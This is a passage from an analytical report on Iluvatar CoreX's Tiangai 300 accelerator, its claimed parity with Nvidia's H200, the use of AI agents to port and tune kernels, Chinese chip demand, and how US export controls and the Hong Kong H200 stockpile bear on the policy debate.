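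The cost of tuning per card also depends on the size of the order. If tuning takes an engineer five days at 3,000 yuan a day, it costs 15,000 yuan in total. That is 7,500 yuan per card for a customer with two cards and 15 yuan per card for a customer with a thousand. Large buyers can easily afford the work, but small ones need Iluvatar to do it for them. The company has just over 650 research and development staff and has served more than 380 customers, so it can't give each customer a permanent team.

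### How far AI agents lower the cost of switching

Iluvatar's answer is to let AI agents do some of its engineers' work. 雷峰网 describes the intended process. Engineers write down proven procedures, diagnostic methods and acceptance tests as "skills". An agent follows them, runs the existing tools, reads the results and chooses the next step. It uses performance traces to help work out whether arithmetic, memory, synchronisation or scheduling is holding up a service. If a kernel needs changing, the agent writes candidates in FlyDSL, a language for writing kernels, compiles them, checks their output and times them on the real chip.

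Kernel work suits agents well because a program can check the result. It compares each new version's output with that of the original CUDA version, within a tolerance, and measures its speed, so an agent can try hundreds of versions overnight. In 2026 this has probably removed much of the work of adapting a well-known model. Iluvatar's figures also suggest this, although they come from its own examples and 网易 does not name the models.

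Agents help less with problems that have no quick test. A fault that appears once a week on a thousand cards, or a rounding error that harms a model only after a long training run, still takes time and hardware to find. An agent also depends on accurate tools. Shi Jiasheng, who leads Iluvatar's software work, told journalists that the compiler, runtime, algorithm libraries and performance tools remain the foundation. Even with faster kernel writing, a company moving a live service has to train its operators and keep spare parts for a second kind of machine.

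Easier switching also both helps and hurts Iluvatar. If an agent can move a model from Nvidia to a Tiangai 300 in an afternoon, another agent can move it to a Huawei or Cambricon chip, or back to Nvidia, just as quickly. Software would then do less to keep customers with either Nvidia or Iluvatar. Price, speed and reliable delivery would matter more, and larger rivals have an advantage in at least reliable delivery.

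### What large buyers choose

Market shares are a poor guide to what Chinese companies would buy if they could choose freely. In 2024, when American rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, domestic general-purpose GPUs had only 17.4% of the market, according to the forecast that Chen cites. Most spending went to foreign products, even though the versions sold in China were weaker than those available elsewhere. The Chinese share rose steeply only as Nvidia's supply dwindled and Beijing encouraged companies to buy domestic chips.

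Caixin's digest gives two reasons for the earlier preference: Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in training large models, and their software was less mature. As a result, Chinese chipmakers reportedly depended on contracts from governments and telecom carriers, which matches what The Standard's source said about Iluvatar. This evidence predates the Tiangai 300. A card that matched the H200 would weaken the first reason more than the second.

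The ByteDance talks are the best sign that private demand is growing. ByteDance has its own engineers, runs a huge volume of inference and can test chips carefully. Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?*, reports that analysts consider Iluvatar the second-tier Chinese chipmaker best placed to benefit from ByteDance's spending. Yang Delong, an economist at First Seafront Fund, also sees Chinese firms increasingly turning to domestic suppliers, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

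But ByteDance was looking for a third major domestic supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon, mostly for inference. Lv and Chen report that the company has separated its supply of inference and training chips, so it can buy large numbers of Iluvatar's products for its chatbot and still prefer Nvidia for training. In none of the reported deals did a large private customer that could get H200s at a known price order Tiangai 300s instead, then order more after using them for a few months. Such a deal would be better evidence of preference.

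## What a Chinese match for the H200 means for export controls

Very few Chinese companies have been able to choose between the H200 and the Tiangai 300 since mid-November 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company no longer ships licensed Hopper chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

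Iluvatar had shown its comparison three weeks earlier, when Chinese companies could still hope to buy the H200. Washington had cleared the chip for China in return for a 25% payment, which is one reason NetEase treats it as the obvious chip to compare against. A Chinese chip that matched the H200 would affect the arguments for both withholding and selling it.

### How the H200 became legal to sell

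The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Until January 2026, officials refused licences for chips like the H200 by default. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

The government collects the fee as an import tariff, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. A laboratory tests a sample before the chips leave for China.

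The licensing conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Performance | Total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |
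| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau no more than 50% of shipments to customers in the United States |
| American customers | No delay to their orders and no diversion of foundry capacity |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory confirms the chip's specifications |
| Remote users | The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |

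The H200 scores 15,832 and has 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth, so it qualifies. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both performance limits, with a score of 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The rule limits the performance of each chip as well as the total quantity. The bureau wrote that the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May, the US government had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

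### Few deliveries and a stockpile in Hong Kong

The approvals led to few deliveries at first. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese processors first for inference. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) relays this guidance from The Information.

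The guidance reserves the inference market for Chinese chips, and that is where Iluvatar has its best evidence. It also suggests that in July Beijing still saw the H200 as worth importing for training. Iluvatar has published no training comparison with the H200.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries to China in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

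American rules made that difficult. The bureau still presumes it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites abroad, but it counts Hong Kong as part of China, so the city was one of the few places that could satisfy both governments. Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong doesn't have enough power to run the chips.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small numbers had also entered the mainland through intermediaries.

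Nvidia's sales suggest that Chinese customers had not yet paid for most of the stockpile. In August the company forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 60,000 to 96,000 chips. A stockpile of 600,000 would be worth at least $15 billion at those prices, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of it as sales or the estimate of its size is too high.

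The shortage on the mainland has pushed up unofficial prices. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times its price a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan, or roughly $111,000, per card. The earlier cost example assumed $40,000 per H200. If the H200 instead cost $111,000 and the Tiangai 300 cost $40,000, the Tiangai 300's tokens would be about 61% cheaper than the H200's. So a Chinese card can be the better purchase even if it is slower than the H200.

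### What the rules allow in December 2026

A mainland company that wants a new H200 needs an American export licence, Chinese permission to import it and a supplier willing to ship it. The January rule appears to remain in force, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list it among the provisions Washington changed in November. The immediate obstacles are Nvidia's halt and Beijing's import limits.

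Kress's announcement came a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognises that national security is "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reads the halt as Nvidia's choice to stop testing Washington's patience. Nvidia may also have seen little point in shipping more chips to a full warehouse.

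A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips outside China. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. Data centres that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

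Iluvatar may not be on the US Entity List, which bars the foreign companies on it from receiving most American technology without a licence. Washington added two of Iluvatar's rivals, Biren and Moore Threads, in October 2023 but did not add Iluvatar, and neither ServerNews nor 网易 mentions a later listing in its report on the Tiangai 300.

The general rules still affect Iluvatar. The November rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted. In May 2025 the bureau warned that advanced Chinese AI chips were probably made in breach of American rules, and that companies using them risked penalties. It named three Huawei chips as examples. If the Tiangai 300 matches the H200, it could fall under the same warning, which would discourage buyers outside China.

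### Selling to keep China dependent

Huang argues that refusing to sell to China creates competitors. A Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has to adapt its software to domestic chips, and its orders help fund the next generation of those chips. Nvidia loses revenue and, eventually, the advantage of being the platform everyone already uses. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

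Kessler made a similar argument for the administration in a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

A Chinese chip equal to the H200 would support part of this argument. It would mean that controls had not stopped China from reaching that level, and that Chinese companies denied the H200 could get the same capability at home. American regulations on supercomputers and chip production, in a section the January rule amended, already list an equivalent foreign product as a separate factor in reviewing licences. The Tiangai 300 might not qualify, because the product must be outside American licensing requirements, and the American government may claim authority over any chip made with American equipment.

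But a real match would also weaken the argument for selling the H200 to China. A Chinese company that can buy an equally good chip at home depends on Nvidia only through its existing software, which AI agents are making easier to move to other chips. Selling the H200 would create the most dependence if Chinese chips were clearly worse.

Beijing's behaviour is another problem for this side. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy, as Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks China's leaders care more about finding customers for domestic chipmakers than about access to Nvidia's superior chips. If he is right, Washington cannot create dependence just by offering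 the chip.

Chinese companies themselves are much keener to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The orders are strong evidence that large buyers still want Nvidia's products, though they don't show how much of that demand comes from its software and how much from a shortage of chips.

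### Limiting the total

Opponents of the sales care more about China's total computing power than about its best card. Technopolis News describes them as "China hawks" who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power and preserve the American lead in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that selling such chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in the issue, as Huang did.

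On this view, an excellent Chinese chip changes little if its maker can produce only a small number. Training a larger model or serving more users takes more cards, and China's production is limited by scarce manufacturing capacity and memory, so every imported H200 adds to the total number of cards China has. Supporters of controls can also point out that the Tiangai 300 came out more than two years after the H200 went on sale.

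The difference between quality and quantity is clear when the known supplies are converted into H200s:

| Supply | Chips | Roughly equal to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend 910C systems | 384,000 | 303,000 H200s | In use |
| ByteDance's possible order from Iluvatar | 50,000 | At most 52,500 H200s | Under discussion in June |
| Nvidia H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 H200s | Awaiting Chinese approval |
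| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards | 3 million | At most 910,000 H200s | Ordered |
| Foreign cloud services | Not given | 2.8 million H200s | Forecast for 2027, before the November rule |

The Huawei row multiplies the more than 1,000 systems that the company says are in use by 300 petaflops each. It leaves out Huawei's other chips and every other Chinese maker, so China's total is higher. The Iluvatar row assumes that all 50,000 chips are Tiangai 300s with 1.05 times the H200's throughput, although many would probably be the cheaper Zhikai. The RTX Pro 5500 row uses a processing score of 4,800, the highest a chip can have without facing the main restrictions. Those cards may be slower than that, and their memory and links may limit them further.

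Even if the Tiangai 300 were twice as fast as the H200, 50,000 of them would provide a sixth of the computing power of the stockpile in Hong Kong. To match the whole stockpile at 1.05 times the H200's speed, Iluvatar would need to make about 571,000 cards, while analysts expected it to ship just over 100,000 chips of all kinds in 2026. Parity per card is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power the controls are keeping from China.

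The largest figure in the table, for chips outside China, comes from a ServerNews headline. As a rough check, Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would buy 1.1 to 1.55 million B200s, with the computing power of 2.5 to 3.5 million H200s. The true number would be lower because the revenue also covers networking equipment, but both estimates suggest that foreign data centres matter more than the H200 licences.

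Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says this may have happened in data centres abroad. For the developers of those models, the H200 was already a second choice, and a Chinese equivalent would not replace the Blackwell chips they would lose if the new rule works.

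### Whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one

The two sides make different assumptions about what limits Chinese production. If Chinese makers already sell every chip they can produce, imported H200s add to China's computing power one for one. If they could make more but lack orders, each H200 may replace a Chinese chip and slow the industry's growth.

Suppose Chinese makers produce chips equivalent to 300,000 H200s a year and their output grows by 50% annually. A single sale of 200,000 H200s takes away some of their orders, so their output grows by only 35% in the first year before returning to 50%. Over three years they produce the equivalent of about 214,000 fewer H200s, and China ends up with slightly less computing power than without the sale. But if a shortage of manufacturing equipment limits their growth, the sale doesn't reduce their output and China gains all 200,000.

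The evidence from late 2026 favours the second case, at least in the short run. Prices for H200 servers have tripled, and China's largest internet companies are ordering millions of weaker cards, which would be surprising if Chinese makers had many good chips left unsold. Over time, orders matter more because they pay for new designs, software and factories. Beijing is holding back H200s that its own companies want, which suggests it expects this effect to be important.

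### Who gains from a claim of parity

Iluvatar has obvious reasons to publish a favourable comparison. Its shares had more than tripled before the July placement (Dina, 2026, *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m*). It is also a small company in this market. Its revenue for the first half of 2026, converted to dollars, was $141 million (Peddie, 2026, *Iluvatar CoreX turns demand into profit*). Nvidia's revenue from licensed Hopper products in one quarter was $2.4 billion, about 17 times as much. A credible match with the H200 could bring in customers who would not otherwise have considered Iluvatar.

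The claim helps Beijing too, because it makes limits on H200 imports look less harmful to Chinese companies. It would also have helped Huang, whose argument for selling relied on China having strong competitors, while opponents of the sales have reason to play it down. These motives are good reasons to check the result, which still comes from a single outside test with unpublished conditions, but they are not evidence that the measurement is wrong.

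### What would change the policy argument

Production figures would be more informative than another benchmark. If Iluvatar, Huawei and their rivals were together delivering several hundred thousand H200-class cards a year, with a secure supply of memory, withholding the H200 would hurt China much less. Unsold Chinese chips would also strengthen the case for exports, since they would mean that a lack of orders was limiting production. A comparison with the H200 in training on a large cluster would matter because training is the use for which Beijing was still willing to let in Nvidia's chip.

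The mainland price of an H200 server is an early indicator that doesn't depend on any company's claims. If it falls while imports remain blocked and demand for computing keeps growing, Chinese chips are probably replacing the H200. If it stays near 6 million yuan, buyers either cannot get enough of the alternatives or do not consider them equal. A decision by Beijing to admit the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong in bulk would suggest that domestic supply is falling short.
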